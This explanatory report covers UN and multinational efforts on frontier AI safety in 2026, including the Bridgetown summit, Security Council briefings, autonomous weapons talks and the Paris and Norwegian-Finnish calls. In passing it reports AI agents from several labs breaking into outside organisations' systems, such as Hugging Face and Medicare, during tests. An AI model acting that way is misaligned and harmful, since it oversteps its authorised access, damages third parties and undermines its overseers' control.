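The UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported beforehand that about 150 people would take part, in person or online, including ministers from Norway and Finland and the heads of AI safety institutes. The German newspaper Berliner Zeitung put the number at more than 250, citing the UN's advance information. The organisers did not plan to negotiate a text.

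Their main aim was to start work on the multilateral risk framework. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said the framework would give countries a structure for building their own AI safety systems and would not be a treaty or a regulation. According to WAM (2026), Guterres likewise used his opening speech to call for national approaches that work together because they use the same terms and produce comparable assessments, rather than one set of rules for everybody.

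| Element of the framework | What Guterres wants | What exists already |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Common methods and comparable results | Tests mostly designed by the developers |
| Safeguards and standards | A common baseline that countries adapt | Rules that differ widely between countries |
| Transparency | Reports of serious incidents and near misses across borders | Public databases, and an EU reporting duty for high-risk systems |
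| Independent evaluation | Outside checks on the most powerful models | A few national institutes, with voluntary access |
| Capacity | The ability to test AI in local conditions | 27 centres in a UN-supported network |

Comparable tests are probably the easiest part to agree on, because they leave each government free to decide how much risk to accept. Independent oversight of frontier models would be the hardest, because a framework that is neither a treaty nor a regulation cannot oblige a company to admit an evaluator. Oversight would therefore depend on national laws or the companies' goodwill.

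Sharing incident reports helps only if the recipient has people who can respond. Gill cited a World Bank finding that high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams in total, while low-income countries have six. There are roughly 25 low-income countries, so at least three-quarters of them have no team. A timely warning about a runaway agent would reach a ministry in such a country, but perhaps nobody who could block the agent. Training a response team would help these governments more than joining another channel.

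The summit also produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the call urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants suggested that countries in the same region share a pool of AI chips so that each has a basic level of computing power.

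Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted stronger measures. Berliner Zeitung reports that, when asked, she agreed that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank and that her government needs an emergency switch to cut off a model. She wanted the switch to be a condition of buying the system. Barbados alone is too small a market to impose this condition on a leading developer, but a large group of buyers with the same clause in their contracts might succeed.

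The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and organisers expected Chinese experts rather than ministers. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either government had committed to anything. It cites an article in which Renata Dwan and Gill recall that neither country had backed earlier central safety initiatives. Gill helped to organise the summit and had an interest in winning both countries over. Both countries did, however, sign the Bletchley Declaration in 2023.

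### "Begin discussions" or finish within a year?

News reports differ on what Guterres asked states to do with the framework. Xinhua reported that he urged them to develop it within a year. The news agency dpa-AFX quoted him as telling reporters that "we are issuing a call from Bridgetown for Member States to begin discussions". Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* quoted him, via Agence France-Presse and in Romanian translation, as calling on states to coordinate their efforts and develop the framework over the next year.

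Guterres seems to have asked both for discussions to begin and for a framework within a year. The requests are compatible, because states that want a framework within a year have to start discussing it at once. The wording suggests that the joint call from Bridgetown was to begin discussions, which matches what Gill had announced before the summit, and that the one-year horizon was Guterres's own appeal, since he gave it in the first person.

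No group of states has publicly accepted the one-year target as a deadline. If discussions are still going on in November 2027, governments can truthfully say they did what the joint call asked. The shorter request is therefore the safer description of what came out of Bridgetown, and the target shows how fast Guterres thinks governments need to move.

### Money for the countries left behind

Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges. According to Berliner Zeitung, the summit's closing declaration names no donors and makes no firm financial commitments. When the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, Spain announced a contribution of €3 million, about a thousandth of the fund's target.

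A $3 billion fund is small by the industry's standards. In Geneva, Guterres put the previous year's private investment in AI infrastructure at nearly half a trillion dollars, so the fund would equal about 0.6% of that. A third of its money could buy about 33,000 chips at $30,000 each, before paying for buildings or electricity. Those chips could not support a serious competitor to the leading companies for long, but they could run and test many existing models, which would help countries that want to check a foreign model in their own languages.

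In a new issue brief, the Panel stressed the value of such testing. Panel member Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria told the summit that models perform markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. The Panel estimates that over 1,000 of the world's more than 7,000 languages have the basic data and digital tools to be included properly.

The network of training centres has made more progress than the fund. More than 20 countries had nominated centres by July, and by November the network had 27 centres across five regions. Nominating an existing institute is much cheaper than paying into a fund, so the nominations show interest more than commitment. Still, this is one of the few UN requests on AI that governments have already acted on.

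### Has anyone changed course?

Gill counted 135 leaders who raised AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, up from three in 2017. The UN deserves only part of the credit for the increase, because chatbots reached over a billion weekly users in the meantime and leaders would have noticed them anyway.

Companies have also changed their behaviour, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the UN. The Panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their risk thresholds, but they had done this before the Panel reported, and each company still sets its own threshold. In September 2026 several American technology companies accepted a voluntary safety code, but Trump, not the UN, brought them together. The incident channel between the United States and China grew out of their own talks.

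At Bridgetown, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, admitted by video that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety". He also said he wanted it to spread more quickly in the global South. The two remarks are compatible if safety tests spread too, but the admission did not commit Microsoft to delaying or withholding anything.

French president Emmanuel Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security. He suggested making agreement to its principles a condition of market access. Unlike any of the UN's own measures, that would give companies a commercial reason to comply. The UN could supply common tests for such an arrangement, and governments or the European Union could enforce it at their borders.

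This harsh verdict may be premature, because new institutions often influence governments slowly. A regulator in Kenya or Bangladesh may eventually cite the Panel's report in a new law, and Guterres could not have hoped for much more in five months. But he has argued that AI is moving too fast for slow institutions. By that standard, the UN's bodies need to affect the decisions of at least one leading AI state or company fairly soon.

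### What comes next

Guterres's successor takes over on 1 January 2027. The Panel and the Dialogue do not depend on who holds the post, because the General Assembly created them and the Panel's members have terms that run into 2029. The framework and the fund are more vulnerable to the change because Guterres proposed them, and a successor with other priorities could stop pursuing them without having to cancel anything.

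The Global Dialogue will hold its second session in New York in May 2027, according to UNOG Newsroom's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will publish its next annual report in time for that session and will also publish shorter briefs on fast-moving subjects, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. Klare notes that the General Assembly has agreed to sponsor sessions only in 2026 and 2027. Governments will review the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, and can then decide whether the Dialogue continues and whether it can adopt more than a summary.

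The May session falls halfway through the year Guterres set for the framework. Two days are far too short to draft it, so states would need to start in smaller groups well before May. A common form for reporting serious AI incidents would be a good first project, since the United States and China already need one for their own channel.

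## What have the Security Council and the talks on autonomous weapons achieved?

The Security Council has held five main meetings on AI since July 2023, but it does not appear to have adopted a resolution or presidential statement. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, have not produced a treaty, although the expert group first met in 2017. Large majorities in the General Assembly have supported resolutions on these weapons and on military AI generally, but these are not binding.

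### The first three meetings

The UK convened the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, when it held the rotating presidency. Members heard from Guterres, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI and urged the Council to "exercise leadership on AI", according to NE Herald's *Guterres calls for AI ‘that bridges divides’, rather than pushing us apart*. He also wanted states to finish negotiating a ban on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026.

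In December 2024, the United States convened the second meeting, chaired by Secretary of State Antony Blinken. According to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the planned briefers were Guterres, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who has long doubted that AI threatens humanity. Members also held informal meetings, where they could hear outside speakers without having to agree on anything afterwards. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists one on AI and hate speech, organised by Albania and the United Arab Emirates in December 2023.

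The third meeting, in September 2025, was an open debate, so countries outside the Council could speak. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired it. Yoshua Bengio, who later became co-chair of the Scientific Panel, said that countries that distrust each other would need new verification technology before they could rely on an AI agreement, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He also supported international "red lines", limits that no developer should cross. Yejin Choi of Stanford asked for smaller models that need less data, and for shared computing power for countries with little of their own.

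Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, made the boldest suggestion about the Council itself. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* reports that he wanted the Council to lead the writing of rules for AI in armed conflict and to enforce them. The Council did not take up his suggestion.

| Meeting | Presidency | Briefers | Main proposals |
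|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | United Kingdom | Guterres, Clark, Zeng | A UN body for AI; a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 |
| December 2024 | United States | Guterres, LeCun, Li | General cooperation |
| September 2025 | South Korea | Guterres, Bengio, Choi | Red lines, verification, wider access |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Bengio, Altman, Amodei, Delangue | Incident reporting, common tests, a ban on AI-aided biological weapons |
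| 24 November 2026 | Latvia | Guterres | Common baselines; talks on an autonomous weapons treaty |

### Four briefers in September 2026

The meeting on 23 September 2026 was the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France convened the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. France argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI gives more people access to expertise they could use for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. A European diplomat gave a more dramatic reason in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*, saying that algorithms reacting to one another might one day start a war. The French argument is easier to defend because the Council has treated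 terrorists' access to biological and chemical weapons as a threat to peace for more than 20 years.

Bengio told the members that "the dangers are real and imminent", Arab News reports. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for licensing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. To issue licences, governments would need a reliable way to tell safe systems from dangerous ones. The Scientific Panel's report on the weakness of current tests suggests they don't have one yet.

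Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it (make it pursue the goals people intend), monitor it and keep it safe. That is a demanding standard, though how strict it is in practice depends largely on who judges the evidence. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted common standards for measuring capabilities, and secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could warn one another.

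Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July, proposed requiring companies to share full agent traces. A trace is a step-by-step record of what an agent did, including the commands it ran and the replies it received. Engineers elsewhere could use the trace of an attack to look for the same steps on their own networks. Attackers could also learn from it, so it would be safer to give defenders the trace first and publish it once they had repaired the faults.

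Unlike the other briefers, Delangue was most worried about unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted more open-source tools to widen access. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so he has a commercial interest in promoting them, but the Panel's figures on concentration support part of his case. A licensing system like Bengio's could make the concentration worse if only large companies could afford to comply.

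All four briefers nevertheless wanted better reporting of AI incidents.

### What happened to Amodei's proposals?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke by video and called AI the most important global security issue. He advised the Council to start with narrow agreements that every country could support (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). His company had not solved the security problem he described either, and had reported four cases that summer in which its Claude models reached outside organisations' real systems during tests.

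His example of a narrow agreement was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already prohibits developing them by any means. In 2004 the Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to outlaw the making of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other non-state groups. These rules therefore already cover using a chatbot to make such a weapon.

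A new agreement would be useful mainly if it required AI developers to take precautions, such as testing models for dangerous biological knowledge before release. Resolution 1540 could serve as a precedent, since the permanent members would again be acting against a shared enemy. The agreement would also have the same weakness as the 1975 convention, which has no inspectorate. The Council had not adopted such a measure by early December.

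Amodei also asked for common global tests for misuse and loss of control, and for ways to evaluate frontier systems and verify states' commitments. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, was receptive. He promised to work towards a single set of global principles and standards, and said Britain would make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That would take the work to a forum where no country has a formal veto, but which cannot bind its members.

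Amodei's request for notification of AI incidents that matter to global security came closest to being met. Two days after the meeting, the United States and China announced their incident channel. He can take little credit for it, because American officials had proposed it to the Chinese before he spoke. It is also narrower than he asked for, since it connects only two governments and a serious incident could affect many more.

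Other members disagreed about who should write the rules. Barrot urged countries to write them together within the UN, while Russia's deputy ambassador said each state should decide its own controls and any dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. On a strict reading of the Russian position, a single government could block any result, and the companies that build frontier AI would have no seat in the dialogue.

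On 24 November the Council returned to the subject in an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Guterres again asked for common baselines and methods of evaluation, but spent more time on war. According to Xinhua, he said AI was already influencing the choice of targets and that armed groups as well as states could obtain such tools. He also warned that AI-made falsehoods can obstruct peace talks by preventing the parties from agreeing on the facts.

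### Why the Council can discuss AI but not regulate it

A country that holds the Council presidency can get a meeting on AI fairly easily, because decisions about the agenda are procedural and the five permanent members cannot veto them. Any permanent member, including the United States and China, could veto a resolution that imposes obligations. A presidential statement is not binding, but all 15 members have to agree to it, so even a non-permanent member can block one.

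No Council member is known to have put a resolution on AI to a vote, so the veto has worked by discouraging attempts. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, published in September 2026, concludes that the permanent members do not agree enough to create a dedicated body or agenda item. It says the Council has "issued statements", which may refer to texts on other subjects that touch on AI, such as the October 2024 presidential statement on scientific developments in general.

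Security Council members can find it hard to agree on even a passing reference to technology. They were due to adopt a presidential statement on terrorism on 11 September 2026. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) describes tense talks beforehand over its wording on certain groups and on new technology. A statement on frontier AI would presumably be harder to agree on, since it would concern the permanent members' own industries.

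The Council also faces a legal difficulty, because it can impose sanctions or authorise force only after determining under Article 39 of the UN Charter that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Center notes that the Council was designed for identifiable actors whose conduct others can attribute to them. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, a company's software carried out the attack, no government seems to have ordered it, and for several days nobody outside the company knew whose agents were responsible. The Council could call such an event a threat to the peace, but it would still have to decide which state should do what.

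The Center recommends adapting the tools the Council already has. The Council could receive regular briefings on AI, and its sanctions experts could report on the technology used by the armed groups they monitor. These steps would need less agreement than creating a new body. They would help with AI in existing wars but would probably do little about an accident at a frontier laboratory.

The Security Council can act quickly when all five permanent members fear the same thing. It adopted Resolution 1373, which requires every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Slow procedures are therefore not the main problem, although the Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues that technology now evolves faster than diplomatic consensus can form and that many UN procedures date from the age of telegrams. A deadly AI accident might give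 the five members a shared fear, but the break-ins of summer 2026 did not.

### Nine years of talks on autonomous weapons

The Geneva talks take place under a 1980 convention that restricts certain conventional weapons, such as blinding lasers. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons there informally in 2014 and later set up the expert group. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. Guterres cited the principles in 2023 as proof that countries can agree at the UN on new technologies. But the principles are not binding and largely restate existing law.

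The group decides by consensus, so any one of the more than 120 parties to the convention can block a result. The parties include Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel, which all have an interest in military AI. Russia has argued that existing law is sufficient. China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them, and it defines them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify.

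Since 2023 the group's mandate has been to draft elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. Many governments favour banning weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulating the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long a weapon may search for targets. They have found it hardest to agree on how much control a human must keep, which could range from approving each strike to only switching on a drone that then picks its own targets for an hour.

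Supporters of a treaty also went to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstentions | United States | Russia | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against | A report on states' views |
| December 2024, Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against | Consultations in New York open to all members |
| November 2025, Assembly's disarmament committee | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Against | Completion of the Geneva group's draft elements |

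These votes show how isolated the opponents are but have not changed their behavior. The Assembly did not open treaty negotiations itself, partly because many supporters hoped to keep the military powers involved in the Geneva talks.

Guterres's requests show how little the talks had moved. In July 2023, and again in September 2025, he asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. But on 24 November 2026 he was asking them to launch negotiations. The convention's review conference that month reportedly extended the talks to 2028.

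Armies have not waited for the outcome of the talks. Pakistan's defence minister told the Council in September 2025 that in the recent conflict with India, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another for the first time. He spoke for one side in that conflict, and "autonomous" can mean many things. He also said that AI shortens the time for decisions and so leaves less room for diplomacy.

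### The resolution on military AI

Besides autonomous weapons, armed forces use AI to analyse intelligence, plan operations and suggest targets for humans to approve. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI as a whole, which the Netherlands and South Korea had drafted. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to these systems at every stage from design to use, and asked Guterres to collect states' views.

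Guterres then recommended a dedicated process open to all countries, and the Assembly has since set up recurring discussions, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Neither the resolution nor the discussions impose limits. Guterres also wants humans to make every decision on the use of nuclear weapons, a subject on which Biden and Xi had already reached their own understanding in November 2024.

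Frontier AI is hard to place in this arrangement. The Scientific Panel can study only civil uses, while the military discussions cover uses by armed forces. A commercial model that an army adapts to choose targets is relevant to both, and there is some risk that neither will examine it properly.

### What this predicts for frontier AI

The Geneva record suggests that talks on frontier AI requiring every participant's consent would produce general principles within a few years and then stall over binding limits. By 2028, the expert group will have been at work for 11 years. At that pace, participants in talks that began with the Global Dialogue in July 2026 would still be discussing the elements of an agreement in 2037.

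The comparison with autonomous weapons is weaker for dangers that rivals share. A state may want autonomous weapons because they help it win, but no state wants its own AI to escape control, or terrorists to learn how to make a pathogen. Governments therefore have more reason to agree on preventing accidents and misuse than on giving up a weapon. The comparison is much closer for limits on capability, because a government may see a more powerful model, like an autonomous drone, as a military advantage.

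The Geneva group has also been attempting something harder than what most of the September briefers wanted. Governments could accept a duty to report incidents without defining human control or giving up a weapon system. A better precedent for that duty than the Geneva talks would be the 1988 agreement to give notice of missile launches, which the United States and the Soviet Union reached quickly.

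Private ownership of advanced AI could make international rules easier or harder to agree on. Amodei and Altman asked governments for common standards, which arms manufacturers seldom do, and that may make it easier for ministers to accept rules. But a company risks little by voicing support in the Council chamber while no rule is in prospect, and its support may fade once there is a text with real obligations.

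Countries frustrated by the need for consensus can negotiate a treaty among themselves. Some did so for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the same 1980 convention had produced less than they wanted. Each treaty took less than two years to negotiate, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither. The mine treaty still achieved a great deal, because many countries that had used or stockpiled mines joined it. A frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would cover very few of the companies it was meant to restrain, though its members could still set conditions for selling AI in their own markets.

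## Which governments and companies want international rules, and who refuses them?

More than 30 governments have signed a call to explore an international institution for frontier AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also want common rules. The United States rejects any global authority over the technology. China says the UN should lead, but it was not among the first signatories of either of the two main appeals that governments launched in autumn 2026. Nearly all of these governments and companies have a commercial or strategic interest in their position, which does not make it wrong but helps explain what each leaves out.

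### Why the United States says no

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, Arab News reports. His reasons were mainly economic. He did not want to stifle growth, expected AI to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and said that the United States led China "by a lot". But he also said the Department of Justice would watch AI closely.

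Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, made a more careful case to the Security Council the next day. According to the Polish broadcaster RMF24, he agreed that frontier AI was advancing fast but saw no reason to halt or restrict it through new global structures. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that he wanted governments to build their own expertise and institutions, and to cooperate by sharing best practice. A year earlier he had told the Council that progress would depend on free citizens and sovereign nations rather than on bureaucratic management.

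There are good arguments for Kratsios's approach. A national government can search a company's offices, fine it or prosecute its managers, and the UN cannot. Nobody knows yet which safety rules work best, so countries may learn more by trying different rules than by binding all 193 to the same mistaken ones. The approach also allows shared tests and incident reports, two of the things Guterres asked for.

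Supervision by one country works less well for people outside it. On the day Kratsios spoke, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into Medicare in June. Australians had no say in how American officials supervised OpenAI, and better Australian institutions could not have stopped the agent from leaving OpenAI's systems.

The United States does not object to all international verification. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. The system would use AI to check for violations of the convention, not to check AI itself, and he did not explain how it would work. The offer was still notable because the United States had rejected a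 draft protocol in 2001 that would have given the convention inspectors.

American companies would bear most of the burden of a global AI inspectorate, because the United States dominates the world's large AI clusters. A government that believes its country is ahead in AI has a reason to dislike rules that would apply mainly to its own companies.

### Why China prefers the UN

Xi Jinping set out China's general position in his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. He argued that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system, and opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back. He wanted the UN to host discussions on an international institution. At the Security Council in September 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and international cooperation.

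In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, and Xi promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that November. It was still a proposal then, without agreed powers. The organisation could help poorer countries obtain models, training and equipment, but it might also compete with the UN bodies that China says should lead.

Xi attended the Shanghai conference in July 2026 where Guterres said that every nation needs a seat. According to Global Issues, Guterres also said that a third of humanity is still offline and that computing power and investment are concentrated in a few countries and companies. Beijing can easily agree with all of this. American controls keep the best chips out of China, so a principle that no group of countries may hold others back would directly help Chinese companies. Chinese developers also publish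 many open-weight models, which poorer countries can use without paying an American supplier.

China has so far given up little by supporting the UN, because no binding UN rule on frontier AI is in prospect and China could veto one in the Security Council. A specific plan for checking what Chinese developers do would better test that support. The Norwegian-Finnish call comes fairly close to such a plan. It asks UN members to build on existing international mechanisms, as China says it wants, but it also asks for verification. China did not sign at the launch, perhaps because of the request for verification or because European governments had written the text.

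### A call for an institution

The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched their appeal in New York on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text, which has three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
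2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the text's signatories agree only to explore an institution, which would convene governments when a threshold is reached but could not order anyone to stop. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds. The text also does not specify who would make the tests mandatory.

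Singapore's reasons for signing are typical of a small state that uses frontier AI but does not control it. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said his country wanted to benefit from AI, but that AI's risks cross borders, so effective safeguards require cooperation (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Singapore has fewer customers to offer foreign developers than a large country does, so it has less leverage when threatening to make its own rules and gains more from rules that many countries share.

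Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, considers the initiative a distraction. He argues that governments have lost control of the companies, not of the technology, and that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He is right that a break-in by an AI agent may already be illegal, but hacking laws usually require intent, which is hard to prove when a company did not know what its software was doing. They also do little for a country that has no access to the evidence and no jurisdiction over the company.

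Norway plans to make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

On 9 November, Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. They produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which both governments and companies signed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) groups the promises under evaluation, responsibility and information sharing.

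Frontier developers promise to disclose what their models can do, where they fail and what risks are known. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and to be able to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. Internal use matters because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, not serving customers. But developers cannot shut down copies of open-weight models that others have downloaded. The text acknowledges the danger of "abliteration", altering an open model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but does not propose a remedy.

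The signatory governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and accept that the law should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. They also agree to publish the less sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. On incidents, they promise mainly to improve existing reporting arrangements and explore whether a new mechanism would help.

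The published versions of the Paris call differ by one word. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". The addition has little practical effect, since none of the commitments explains how one government would check another.

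The lists of signatories changed as well, which explains why news reports disagree.

| Date in 2026 | Norwegian-Finnish call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission | Not yet launched |
| 9 November, Canadian list | | 6 countries, 10 companies |
| 10 November, Dutch list | | 9 countries, 9 companies |
| About 20 November, UN envoy's count | 32 countries and the European Commission | 17 countries, 10 developers |
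| 23 November, Macron's count | | 18 heads of state and government, 11 AI leaders |

The first list of signatories to the Norwegian-Finnish call has 22 names because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Compared with the Canadian list for the Paris Call, the Dutch list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. HeadTopics carries the UN envoy's later figures.

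US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris meeting, but the United States did not sign the Paris Call. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The wording alone does little to explain the American refusal. The text leaves safety standards to "competent national authorities" and otherwise relies mostly on shared methods and information, which is close to what Kratsios had recommended. Washington may have disliked the language on regulation and cross-border damage, or may not have wanted to join the other signatories.

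According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the French presidency called the Paris Call the first declaration to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response to frontier risks. That claim seems overstated, because 16 companies, including Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, had already promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to set risk limits for their own models. The Paris Call sets no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA criticized it as weak. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French announcement contained no timetable or penalties.

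Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, agreed with everything in the Paris Call but thought it would fail without regulators to follow up, as earlier voluntary promises had. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also reports that Canada had just announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, one of the signatories. The government would therefore be supervising a company it had invested in.

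Macron has a similar interest in Mistral, the leading French developer. In early December he said Europe had no choice but to accelerate and could "win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). He may well want both safety and a larger European industry. But rules agreed now would apply first to American and Chinese systems, so they would burden French companies less than their competitors.

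### Access and a voice

Many developing countries worry more about going without AI than about losing control of it. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, warned in Paris in February 2025 that the technology revolution must not leave the global South behind (The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*). Kenya and South Africa signed the Norwegian-Finnish call for stronger oversight that does not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits.

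Access and safety can conflict. A ban on releasing powerful open-weight models would keep a dangerous tool from criminals, but it would also prevent a hospital in Nairobi from using such a model for free. If the hospital had to rent a model instead, it would depend on an American or Chinese company's prices and on permission from that company's government. Developing countries therefore have a good reason to insist that any restriction come with guaranteed access to something equivalent, though neither appeal promises that.

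According to a UN transcript, a speaker at UN talks on cybersecurity said that most states may have felt "a little bit left aside" by debates about the transatlantic relationship or a race between the most advanced powers. The speaker argued that if AI is as transformative as everyone agrees, all states should take part in the discussions.

Britain plans to raise the subject at the G20, which it chairs in 2027. The G20 includes the two leading AI states, India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union. At a meeting on 9 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and linked cooperation on risk to progress against cancer and dementia. Pairing the two might attract governments that would ignore a meeting about danger alone. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed at the same meeting that countries could monitor models in different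 ways, so even supporters of cooperation may not want identical rules.

### Companies and scientists

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier", set out a plan with three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. According to RMF24, Amodei later told the Security Council that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to ensure that each new system it released was safe.

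Companies need governments for the second step, because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products can break competition law. They also have commercial reasons to want common rules. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the leaders, so a coordinated slowdown would harm each of them less than slowing down alone. Both had also had to explain why their agents broke into other organisations' systems, and rules that applied to everyone would help restore customers' trust. Altman told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions. That is a reasonable view, and sharing those decisions would also spread the blame if one went wrong.

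Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, saying that every AI company must make sure its own technology is safe. His argument has some merit, because a company knows its systems better than a committee does and should not wait for a treaty before repairing them. But Meta's own models had also hacked outside organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times, so good intentions were evidently not enough there either. Meta was also trying to catch up with the leading developers, and an industry-wide slowdown could have kept it behind for longer.

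Jensen Huang had made a sharper version of the objection in June 2025, when he headed the chip maker Nvidia. He said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and accused him of believing AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Huang thought developers who wanted safety should work in the open. Any limit on training would make Nvidia's chips less valuable, so his interest in the outcome was at least as large as Amodei's.

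Scientists have generally gone further than companies. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and some employees of AI companies, called on governments to agree on enforceable red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Maria Ressa, who later became co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, announced the call during the General Assembly. CeSIA, which helped to organise it, had asked for the risk limits that are missing from the Paris Call. Three weeks before the deadline, governments have still not agreed on enforceable red lines.

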